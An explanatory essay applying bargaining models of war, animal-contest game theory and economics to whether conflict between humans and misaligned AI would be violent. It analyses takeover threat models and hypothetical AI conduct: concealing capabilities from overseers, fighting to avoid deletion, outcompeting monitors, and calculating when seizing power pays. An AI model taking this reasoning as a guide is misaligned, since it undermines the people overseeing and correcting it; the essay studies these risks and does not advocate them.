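# Would conflict between humans and advanced AI be extremely violent? How stakes and power shape restraint

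## What the question is, and why most conflicts stop short of war

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. If such systems became powerful enough to act against people, the two sides would be in conflict, meaning that they would want incompatible things and each could act to get what it wanted. Governments, companies and armed groups are in conflict all the time, and usually one side backs down or the two sides compromise. Discussions of AI risk, however, often assume that conflict with AI would lead to a war of extermination.

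The economist Christopher Blattman claims in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* that for every war in history, people avoided a thousand others by talking and making concessions. The thousand is a figure of speech. The claim sounds odd, he explains in the Next Big Idea Club's *Why We Fight*, because nobody writes books about the times people don't fight. In one such case, Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents, as the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War*. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the example of the Louisiana Purchase, where threats of war in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

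It is less clear whether any of this applies to AI. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that the conditions that usually keep human conflicts peaceful could well be missing between humans and AI systems. He thinks the peace people are used to depends on familiar opponents, slow changes in power and shared conventions, none of which is guaranteed with a new kind of mind.

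### Conflict, violence, extreme violence

Three questions are easy to confuse. Would humans and AI systems come into serious conflict? If so, would either side turn to violence? And if one did, would the violence be extreme, on the scale of mass killing or an attempt to wipe out the other side?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. As an illustration, even odds at each step would put the chance of extreme violence at one in eight. Some factors also push the answers in opposite directions. More destructive weapons make fighting less likely, because they give both sides a better reason to settle, but they make any fighting that does break out worse.

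Goldstein defines war as violent conflict that is large in scale, sustained and aimed at a goal. By that definition, a strike by AI workers, which he imagines as an early form of collective action, isn't a war. Neither is a single act of sabotage or an accident that kills many people.

AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of humans. It need not kill everybody, though people often use the word as if it did. AI systems might take over with hardly any deaths if people gave in because resistance looked hopeless, or if they had already handed so much of government and industry to AI systems that they had little left to resist with. Some human coups go roughly this way. A great many people could also die without a takeover. An AI revolt could fail after killing millions, or humans could win a war against AI systems with terrible loss of life.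 Goldstein points out, for instance, that the data centres they would need to attack may stand inside cities.

Even a good argument that an AI would have little reason to kill people doesn't show that people would stay in control. Humans who fought to prevent a takeover might also cause more deaths than the takeover would have.

### Why there is nearly always a deal

Fearon asks why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. If they could agree beforehand on roughly the result that fighting would produce, both would avoid those losses. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both that one side expected to gain from it and why that side couldn't get the same thing with smaller losses by negotiating.

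Much traditional writing on war fails this test. One popular explanation is that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them. Fearon accepts that this lets states use force, but objects that it gives them no reason to choose a more destructive method over a less destructive one. A common argument about AI, that a sufficiently powerful system would attack because nothing would prevent it, has the same gap. It may be right that the system would attack, but the argument also needs a reason why the system would choose that over a less destructive way to get what it wants.

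In the bargaining model of war, two parties, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, such as territory, money or computing power. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest.

- On average A gets p(1 − d) from fighting, so A will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much.
- On average B gets (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting, so B will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

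Multiplied out, the upper limit is p(1 − d) + d, which lies exactly d above the lower one. Everything between the two limits is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the share of the prize that war would have destroyed. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B gets from war and not the most that B would let A have. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the same model with B's side correct.)

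Suppose the sides are evenly matched, so that p = 0.5, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so that d = 0.2. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. A will accept any share of at least 0.4, and B will concede up to 0.6. They may haggle bitterly over whether A gets 0.42 or 0.58, but either split leaves both better off than war would.

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so any whole-dollar split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting would. In his version, each side has its own cost of war, measured relative to what it stands to gain, so even a war that would do little damage can be a bad idea if there is little to win.

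Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There has to be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. The prize has to be divisible. And each side has to like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks most leaders meet that last condition, with Hitler as a possible exception. If both sides are risk-averse, meaning they prefer the sure half, there is a deal both prefer to war even if fighting would harm neither of them. We can't assume that an AI system would have the same attitude to risk as a head of government.

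Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate an opponent's choices and plan around them, and have a roughly human level of power. The restriction on power matters because a much weaker system would be little threat, and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain. His argument covers the wide range in between, where an AI could do serious damage but could still lose.

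Goldstein doesn't specify who "the AIs" would be. They might be one agent, a swarm of copies or a government made up of different systems, and the war might be a civil war inside a human state. He thinks the arrangement matters less than the strategic situation. This is probably the weakest part of the set-up, since humanity has no common government to bargain through either. Fearon makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he believes such cases matter a lot in practice. Goldstein himself describes an AI version, in which politicians start a fight with AI systems as a diversion after those systems have put many people out of work. A model with two unified parties leaves out this way for a war to start.

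### How the deal can fail

Wars happen when something keeps the parties from settling. They may disagree so much about who would win that no split looks acceptable to both. They may agree on the odds, but one side can't trust the other to keep a deal, especially when one of them is growing stronger. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

The standard example of an indivisible prize is a throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would rule Spain, and Fearon remarks that it probably occurred to nobody that the candidates could take turns. He thinks truly indivisible goods are rare, because the parties can usually pay each other off or bring in another issue. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

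Powell extends the lottery idea to a prize that A and B can't divide at all. War is then a destructive way of drawing lots for it. They could draw lots directly, with the same odds, and avoid the destruction. In the example above, this would raise each side's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. Both would therefore prefer the draw to war, but the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a problem of trust. Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology can rule out a coin toss in the first place. Powell's argument implies that even if humans and AI can't share ultimate control, as people often say, that doesn't quite settle whether they must fight. It is hard to imagine, though, who would make the loser of such a lottery hand over control.

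None of this predicts which disputes will end in war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions on Fearon's list are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one particular crisis led to fighting is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, the model is good for identifying what raises the danger of war but bad for forecasting a single case, and with humans and AI there might be only one case that matters.

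### Misjudging who would win

In the even contest with a fifth of the prize at risk of destruction (d = 0.2), a deal can become impossible if each side is a little too sure of itself. If both put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent, A wants at least 0.48 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.52, so a deal is still barely possible. If both put it at 65 per cent, A wants at least 0.52 and B will concede at most 0.48, so no deal is possible. In general, there is no deal both sides would accept once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 here.

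Some overconfidence is therefore harmless, and the more destructive a war would be, the more overconfident the parties can be without having reason to fight. If war would destroy half of the prize, a settlement would be ruled out only if the parties' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 2, and they can't. Even two parties who were each certain of victory would do no worse by taking half each. This is mildly reassuring about a ruinous war between humans and AI, provided that both sides would count the destruction as a loss. An AI with copies in many places and no use for farmland might put the cost much lower than humans would.

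Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of the odds in a war. They disagree when each knows things the other doesn't, such as how good its own forces are. They could share this information and avoid war, but Fearon argues that each side also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to mislead. A weak party gains by claiming to be strong. A strong one may gain by hiding what it can do, since an opponent who knew would prepare for it. Everybody understands this, so plain statements carry no information, because a weak party will make whichever claim wins the most concessions as readily as a strong one.

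His example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. The warning changed very little in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffer wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but doing so can start the war it was meant to prevent.

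The risk of war also depends on what the parties are unsure about. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish uncertainty about the other side's costs of war from uncertainty about its strength. If only the costs are uncertain, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept it whatever their private costs. If strength is uncertain, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the parties can sign a binding treaty. The strong will settle only for a large share, and if they could get it just by asking, the weak would ask for it too. The weak are deterred only because asking for more brings a real risk of war.

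Goldstein's worry is about this worse case, doubt about strength. He gives several reasons why it would be unusually bad between humans and AI:

- **AI capabilities are hard to measure.** Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war.
- **There is no record to go by.** Human rivals have often fought each other before, with weapons that both understand. Humans and AI systems never have, and much of the contest might be over information and networks, where few precedents exist. AI systems would also have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses by human standards.
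- **The systems are opaque.** Developers don't write an AI system's plans into it. The plans come out of a training process that rewards whatever works, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere.
- **AI systems decide much faster than people.** It is hard to say in advance how much that speed would be worth.

His evidence on measurement dates from 2023 and 2024, when testing was cruder, so it may be out of date. But the underlying gap hasn't obviously closed. A test can show that a system is good at a task, but a war depends on much more than one side's skill.

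Goldstein himself raises the objection that two sides can find something hard to estimate without disagreeing about it. Two forecasters who both know very little may both say fifty-fifty, which leaves the bargaining range intact. So he adds reasons why the estimates would diverge. Humans and AI systems may weigh the same evidence by quite different methods. Humans may also be complacent. People who regard AI systems as tools that will always obey may take their own victory as certain and see nobody to bargain with. Both sides would also have the usual reasons to bluff, and neither would have a good baseline for checking the other's claims.

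By Fearon's strict standard, bluffing is the only one of these additions that is a problem for fully rational parties, while complacency and clashing methods are ordinary failures of judgement. That seems hard to reconcile with Goldstein's claim that war could come even if both sides played their best strategies. The distinction matters little for estimating how likely a war is, and complacency seems common enough among people to take seriously without a formal proof.

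The list is also one-sided, since most of it concerns how hard it is for humans to assess AI systems. An AI that had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including military history, might judge human strength fairly well, in which case humans would do most of the misjudging.

### Could an AI simply show its strength?

If humans underestimated a powerful AI, it might correct them by doing something harmless that only a very capable system could do. People would then revise their estimate and come to terms. Blattman, writing for the Next Big Idea Club, describes a similar demonstration that worked. In 1994 an American envoy met the general who had seized power in Haiti from the elected president. The envoy played him a video of dozens of military planes taking off, full of soldiers, and explained that the footage was two hours old. The general gave up immediately.

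AI systems may even have advantages over states here. Developers can run software in a test environment and look inside it, while no general staff would let a rival examine it that way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes private information among the causes of conflict involving AI agents, and lists mutual simulation and transparency as directions for research on trust between them.

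Haiti was an easy case, however. Nobody doubted what American forces could do, so the video only had to show that they were on their way, and the general could make no military use of the news. Japan in 1904 was in a much harder position. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win a war, whereas the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon describes how Japan repeatedly offered compromises during 1903 while Russia, confident of its strength, made no real concession. Japan had no way to correct Russia's mistake. Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and if Japan had explained how it meant to win, winning would have become harder.

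An AI whose advantage lay in a weakness humans hadn't noticed would face the same problem, because people would repair the weakness once a demonstration revealed it. The demonstration would also reveal that the system was an opponent, and if humans could still shut it down, they would have strong reason to do so immediately. Only AI systems strong enough to survive discovery could therefore safely show their strength. The rest would do better to stay quiet, leaving humans unsure how strong those systems are. Even a successful demonstration would be weak evidence of how a long struggle would go, and it might be the only impressive feat the system can manage.

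Strength is much harder to fake in a war, and Fearon notes that a rising state may seek one to prove that it is stronger than others think. But fighting also corrects misjudgments. Powell, citing research on civil wars, observes that after a few years the fighters usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Many keep fighting anyway. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Misjudged strength is therefore a decent explanation of how a conflict between humans and AI might turn violent, but it doesn't explain well why the violence would continue until one side was finished.

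Better knowledge does not always bring the parties closer to a settlement. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made increasingly large concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it found out. People who came to understand a misaligned AI's goals might similarly decide that nothing they were willing to give up would satisfy it.

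## How unequal power changes the terms of a settlement

The worked examples so far had two evenly matched sides. If an AI were much stronger than humans, humans might give in without a fight, as the general in Haiti did. But the AI would also have less reason to offer them anything, because it would lose little in beating a weak opponent.

### A one per cent chance of winning

Suppose an AI would win a war against humans with probability 0.99, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 of the prize to the AI, so it will accept any deal that leaves it at least 79.2 per cent, which means humans could get as much as 20.8 per cent. Fighting is worth only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 of the prize to humans, so they will accept anything above 0.8 per cent.

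If the AI could win the same war while destroying only a thousandth of the prize, the bargaining range would almost disappear. Humans could get between 1.0 and about 1.1 per cent of the prize.

Humans have the same chance of winning in both cases, and only the damage differs. The largest share humans can get in a settlement is (1 − p) + pd, where p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the more destructive war, humans' chance of winning contributes one percentage point to this maximum and the destruction contributes 19.8. Doubling their chance of winning to 2 per cent would raise the maximum from 20.8 to 21.6 per cent, while doubling the destruction would raise it to 40.6 per cent. Humans in this position get far more protection from the damage they can inflict than from their small chance of winning.

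That protection is a maximum, and it isn't guaranteed. The least humans would accept is slightly lower in the more destructive war, because there would be less left to win. An AI that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would offer barely more than 0.8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that both sides count the same things as losses, which humans and an AI might not. In Fearon's version of the model, each side has its own cost of fighting. The most humans can get is 1 − p plus the AI's cost, and the least they will accept is 1 − p minus their own. If p is 99 per cent, and war would cost the AI a thousandth of the prize and humans the equivalent of half of it, the maximum is 1.1 per cent and the minimum is below zero, so humans would hand over everything rather than fight. Of the two costs, only the AI's raises the share humans can get, however much humans would suffer in a war.

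A less destructive war is also easier to start by mistake, because the two sides can settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the AI correctly puts its chance at 99 per cent, humans would have to put theirs above 26 per cent to rule out a settlement. If war would destroy only a thousandth, an estimate of 2 per cent would be enough, and it is very easy to imagine humans overestimating their true 1 per cent chance by that much.

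### What it would cost to get rid of people

If the AI is certain to win, p is 1 and the most humans can get is d. An AI that could exterminate humanity and had no use for people would never give them more than it would lose by exterminating them. A peaceful settlement would still be possible in theory, but humans' share might be too small to live on.

Housing about eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh, around 1,300 per square kilometre, would take up more than 4 per cent of the world's land. That excludes farming, which now uses about a third of all land. People could farm more efficiently, but the change would take years. So unless the AI would lose at least several per cent of everything in dispute by going to war, it would probably reject a deal that supported the whole human population, though it might accept one that kept a small part of it alive.

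If an AI could draw on the resources of the whole solar system, a tiny share of them would keep everybody comfortable. But it would first have to get through the early years, when it had only the Earth to draw on and meeting human needs would take a large share of the total. An AI bent on expansion would also value resources most at that stage, because every delay reduces what it can eventually reach.

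Humans could try to get better terms by threatening to destroy things the AI wanted. The AI might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would also destroy much of what humans need to survive.

The human share is limited by how much the AI would lose if it took the resources in the easiest way, which isn't necessarily extermination. If disarming people or moving them elsewhere is easier than killing them, humans have even less to bargain with, but they are also more likely to survive.

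### Why the powerful trade with the powerless

The economist Garett Jones points out that huge gaps in power already exist, and the powerful usually prefer trading with the powerless to destroying them. Many rich countries could conquer a poorer neighbour, but they buy its goods instead.

The standard reply is that this depends on human labour being the main source of value. A conqueror can seize mines and factories but can't easily force people to work well, because they flee, resist or do as little as possible. Conquest would therefore ruin most of what made the neighbour worth conquering. If AI systems could do the same work for the price of the electricity, human labour would be worth very little and people would have to live on their property, which is much easier to take than labour. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native Americans, whose skills they needed, but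 also drove many of them off land the colonists wanted.

The principle of comparative advantage doesn't show that a stronger party will prefer trade to violence. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. But it compares trading only with being left alone, so it doesn't rule out that the stronger party would gain more by killing the weaker one and taking its land. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superior AI. But as Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

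Pessimists often say that people don't trade with ants. Goldstein uses the comparison to show where his own argument stops applying. He writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power approaches its limit.

Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the ant comparison misleads people about why humans and ants don't trade. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She guesses that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of sugar a day, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge. Humans don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a deal to them. Even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be worth agreeing on, and an AI could say that much to humans.

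This is a good correction, but it is less reassuring than it seems. An AI would still pay people to get out of the way only up to what it would cost to remove them. Grace also concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful in a range of niches for a while.

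Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, offers a more developed optimistic case. He imagines a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and needs zinc, which it can either buy from them or steal. It gains more by stealing unless humans punish it, for instance with a fine or a cap on electricity. Humans will punish it only if doing so hurts them less than losing the zinc. In that case, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it buys the zinc.

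Thompson then removes humanity's defences one at a time. If humans can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If there is no rival, a patient AI still takes only part of what people produce, like an autocrat living off taxes, because people who lose everything will produce less next year. Even an AI that would prefer to plunder can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which gives the AI a reason to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that disregards the future and humans who can neither punish it nor leave.

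He acknowledges that humans do worse at each step, but even a harsh autocracy is very different from extermination. But all these protections except punishment require the AI to want what humans produce. If it doesn't, its patience would make people less safe. An AI with no use for their labour but a long-term use for their land would have a reason to clear it once and keep the proceeds forever.

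### When humans are no longer needed

Mohseni takes up exactly this case. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and many people hope that humans and AI will remain in one because each will need the other. He argues that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable:

1. The mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. They are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI, or if it is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning that it cares enough about how they fare.
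3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose their leverage.
4. The mutualism therefore comes to depend on alignment.
5. Alignment lasts only while misaligned variants of the AI reliably suffer for it, whether at the hands of monitors, developers or customers.

So the mutualism will eventually last only as long as those sanctions do. The first premise is a definition. Mohseni derives the claims about leverage and sanctions from a model, but he assumes the loss of leverage.

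In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If the AI gives humans a share x, it keeps 1 − x of its full output. If it works without them, it produces only a fraction θ (theta), which measures how independent of humans it is. Humans can also make a breakdown worse for the AI by destroying a further fraction γ (gamma). An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore give them at most 1 − θ + γ.

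Whether this is enough depends on what people need. In Mohseni's illustrative case, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of the total to live as well as they did before. If the AI could produce 70 per cent of its output without them and would lose another 10 per cent in a conflict, it would be willing to let them have as much as 40 per cent, which is more than the third they need. If it could produce 90 per cent without them, it would let them have at most 20 per cent, which is too little. If it could produce everything without them, its only reason to settle would be to avoid the losses from conflict, so the limit would be the same as in the argument about extermination.

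Capability in itself makes no difference to what such an AI would give humans in return for their help. If it could make ten times as much from the same resources, human help and working alone would both be worth ten times as much to it. An extraordinarily capable AI that still relied on people to build its chips would have good reason to compensate them, while a much less capable one that had automated its whole supply chain might have none.

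An AI's dependence on humans doesn't guarantee them a good deal either. If its bargaining position is strong enough, it will give people only what keeps them working or what they would get if talks failed, whichever is higher. Competition between AI systems can raise the human share to as much as the full value of human help, but competition between humans lowers it. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut each other until none gets more than it would have had without a deal. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a group making up 5 per cent of the population controls the essential input. Without any alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent. When the AI is only 50 per cent independent,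 everyone else already needs it to be highly aligned to be better off. The gap comes from his assumption that the rest of the population bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose, though that assumption is plausible.

The claim about sanctions rests on a calculation. Suppose that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and that aligned variants leave a third of theirs to humans. Misaligned variants, which leave nothing, will spread faster unless their expected loss from sanctions is at least a third. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate half the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is only a quarter, so the misaligned variants take over.

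### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends most on the claim that humans will lose their leverage over AI, for which Mohseni gives reasons but no measurements. AI systems will probably come to need people less, but this could happen long after they become highly capable. An AI might outthink every human engineer years before robots could mine, build and repair everything it ran on. He accepts that AI might always depend on people if new tasks for humans kept appearing. He sensibly recommends tracking how much AI systems still rely on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

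His other reason for expecting leverage to disappear is that a given amount of damage matters less to a richer AI. That is true, but a bigger economy also has more to damage, and a tightly connected one may depend on a few critical points. On the other hand, an AI with spare copies and scattered facilities would be hard to hurt badly. Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger, and the answer matters a great deal because the ability to do damage is the only leverage humans have left once they are no longer needed.

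An AI would need to care about people much less if its wants could be satisfied. Mohseni measures alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, as the weight the AI gives to human welfare over its own goal. If people need a third of all resources and contribute nothing, the required weight is at least 0.35 when the AI's capability is 1 and at least 0.98 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units he picks. The required weight rises towards 1 whatever the units, but only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with human needs. He tested 16,384 combinations of values for the quantities in the model. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the worth of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't grow. The percentage reflects the ranges he chose and isn't a probability.

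Goldstein suggests giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that trade would give them more to lose from war. Mohseni replies that such rights keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade vanish when the AI no longer needs people. After that, somebody has to enforce the law against an AI stronger than humans. Either another AI enforces it, and that AI's attitude to humans matters, or the stronger AI restrains itself, which is a form of alignment.

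He also considers the objection that an AI with no need for humans could leave them alone. He agrees, provided it wants nothing they have, and cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. An AI that wanted land and energy could still make people poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without any conflict, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

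That example also shows that the argument implies little about violence. Its benchmark is how well people lived before AI, and humans could fall short of that by becoming somewhat poorer or by dying out. Mohseni makes a decent case that peace between very unequal parties could be bad for humans. But an AI that could get what it wanted through such a peace would have little need to kill people, unless they refused the terms and fought.

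### When the two sides are closely matched

The University of Maryland's lecture slide *Sequential assessment* describes a model from biology which predicts that animals fight only when they are closely matched. In the model, animals display to find out how well the other can fight and how much it values what they are contesting. The closer they are in ability, the longer their fights last and the greater the toll on them. The slide gives no data to support these predictions, but the reasoning is plausible, because an animal that is plainly weaker gains nothing by fighting to confirm it.

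The model suggests that a war between humans and AI would be longest and most destructive in a middle period, when each side could badly hurt the other but neither could decisively defeat it. Humans could quickly shut down a weak AI, and an overwhelmingly strong one could take control before humans could resist much.

Near equality between humans and an AI is a stronger reason to expect that a war would be terrible than to expect that one would happen. For a given amount of destruction, the bargaining range is equally wide whether the odds of winning are even or 99 to 1. If wars between equals are more destructive, the range between equals is wider and both sides have more reason to settle. Animals can't agree to split a territory and compensate each other for the difference, so their contests end when one gives up, but humans and an AI could at least try to make a deal.

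The peaceful part of the animal model may also not carry over. Animals avoid most fights by displaying their strength, whereas an AI might try to hide it. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, highly capable systems will conceal their abilities whether or not they are aligned, as long as they lose little enough by hiding and are rare enough. Humans might then pass through the period of near equality without noticing. "Closely matched" may not even have a clear meaning when one side is far ahead in computer networks and the other still controls most of the physical world. Each could do enormous damage in its own area, with no agreed way to tell who was winning.

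The weaker animal can also usually walk away and look for food or a mate somewhere else. Humans would have nowhere to go, and an AI facing deletion might have nowhere to go either. A party in that position may keep fighting even when it expects to lose, because it would also lose everything by giving in.

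## How high stakes change the willingness to take extreme measures

How far a party will go in a conflict depends on both what it could win and what it would keep by holding back. A party with a comfortable life to go back to has much more reason to hold back than one with nothing to go back to. Biologists worked this out for animals in the 1970s and 1980s. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI deciding whether to try to seize power, and to people deciding how to stop it.

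### Why some animals fight to the death

Fatal fighting is rare among animals, according to *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*. In the hawk-dove game, the standard model of this restraint, two animals contest a prize worth V. Each can either escalate, fighting until its opponent retreats or an injury stops it, or display, making threats but retreating if the other escalates. An injured animal loses C.

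- If one escalates and the other displays, the first gets V and the second gets nothing.
- If both display, each has an even chance of the prize, worth V/2 on average.
- If both escalate, each has an even chance of winning V and an even chance of injury, worth (V − C)/2 on average.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, show that natural selection favours animals that always escalate if the value of the prize (V) is at least as great as the harm from an injury (C). If V is smaller, selection favours escalating with probability V/C. At that rate, escalating and displaying do equally well, because the risk of meeting another animal that escalates cancels out the gain from scaring off those that only display. If C is 10 and V is 2, each animal escalates a fifth of the time, and both escalate in 4 per cent of contests. If V is 8, both escalate in 64 per cent.

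V is the difference between what an animal gets by winning and what it gets by losing, not the full value of what they are fighting over. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gives the example of two birds trying to settle in an area too small for both. The loser must breed somewhere else, probably somewhere worse, so V is the difference in value between breeding in the contested area and breeding elsewhere. If the other area is nearly as good, V is small even when the contested territory is rich.

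C has a limit too, since an animal can't lose more than the rest of its life. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) models fights that end when one animal gives up or dies, and finds that much depends on how the prize compares with the animal's future. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* (Cronin and Monnin, 2010) gives the condition for fatal fighting as V₀/V < 1 − r, where V₀ is the value of the animal's expected future outside the contest, V is the value of the prize, and r is how closely the two animals are related. For unrelated animals r is zero, so fatal fighting can arise once the prize is worth more than the rest of the animal's future. Full sisters in many ant species have an r of 0.75, so the prize would have to be worth more than four times an animal's future.

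Newly emerged honeybee queens fit this well. At most one can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably sisters. Male fig wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge to mate with. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), a review of fifty years of research, describes both cases. Leimar and McNamara conclude that restraint depends on how much of its future an animal would risk by fighting. The field's original explanation, apparently borrowed from Cold War writing on deterrence, was that animals hold back because their opponents would retaliate, but the review concludes that such threats aren't crucial. If that is right, a threat will do little to restrain an opponent who has no future to protect.

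### The desperado effect

A peaceful convention can create animals with nothing to lose. Suppose every animal respects ownership, so that whoever holds a territory keeps it. This prevents a lot of fighting. But Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, points out that if territories last a long time, empty ones are rare, and no animal can breed without one, then a landless animal that respects the rule will almost certainly never breed.

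If an animal without a territory has a 2 per cent chance of ever finding an empty one, it should attack an owner whenever its chance of winning is above 2 per cent, even if losing means certain death. A display of strength by the owner won't help, because the intruder may already know that it will probably lose. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. As empty territories become rarer, what the intruder stands to lose by fighting falls towards zero.

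The effect depends on whether the losers would lose permanently. Grafen calls a difference between animals divisive if respecting it would leave some on the losing side for the rest of their lives. Adult size is divisive because the smallest adult will stay the smallest, while seniority is not, because a young animal that gives way to its elders will one day be old. A rule that humans always make the final decision would be divisive for an AI that wanted control for itself, since an AI can't become human. The rule would matter much less to an AI that could get most of what it wanted without control.

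Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, make two corrections. First, an owner that loses its territory becomes a desperado itself, so it has as much reason to defend the territory as the intruder has to attack. Second, waiting becomes more valuable when the homeless keep dying in fights, because those who wait then face fewer rivals for the next vacancy. In their model, a population in which everybody always fights is stable when animals without territories die quickly, owners live long and new territories seldom come within reach. Constant fighting is also more likely to be stable when fights are less lethal. In other conditions, a population that starts out with constant fighting tends to evolve at least partial respect for owners.

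Not all the evidence supports the desperado effect. In theory, an older animal should fight harder because it has less future to lose. Lee, Head and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle*, tested this by staging fights over dead mice, which the beetles need for breeding. Among the 73 males they analysed, the older ones were no more aggressive than the younger ones and no more likely to win. Only relative size affected who won. The test isn't very severe, because a losing beetle can often still breed by staying near the mouse the winner has claimed. But it shows that having less to lose doesn't reliably make an animal more violent.

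### When would an AI try to seize power?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar comparison for AI in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He considers an AI that can make plans and stick to them, and that cares about some outcome in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to help bring it about. If an AI has to fetch somebody a coffee in the next five minutes and a takeover would take longer, taking over the world is no use to it.

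An AI like this would compare its best plan for taking over with its best plan that doesn't involve taking over. Carlsmith thinks the choice depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover;
- how much it would value the world it controlled afterwards;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls inhibition;
- how likely it is to succeed;
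- how bad it would be to try and fail.

If we leave inhibition out for the moment, this can be put as an inequality. Let s be the AI's chance of success and U the value it places on an outcome. It will try to seize power if

s × U(win) + (1 − s) × U(fail) > U(peaceful alternative).

Rearranged, this gives the lowest chance of success at which trying is worthwhile:

s > [U(peaceful alternative) − U(fail)] / [U(win) − U(fail)].

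The threshold is what the AI puts at risk by trying, divided by its stakes, which are the difference between winning and losing. Raising the stakes lowers the threshold, and giving the AI more to lose by trying raises it.

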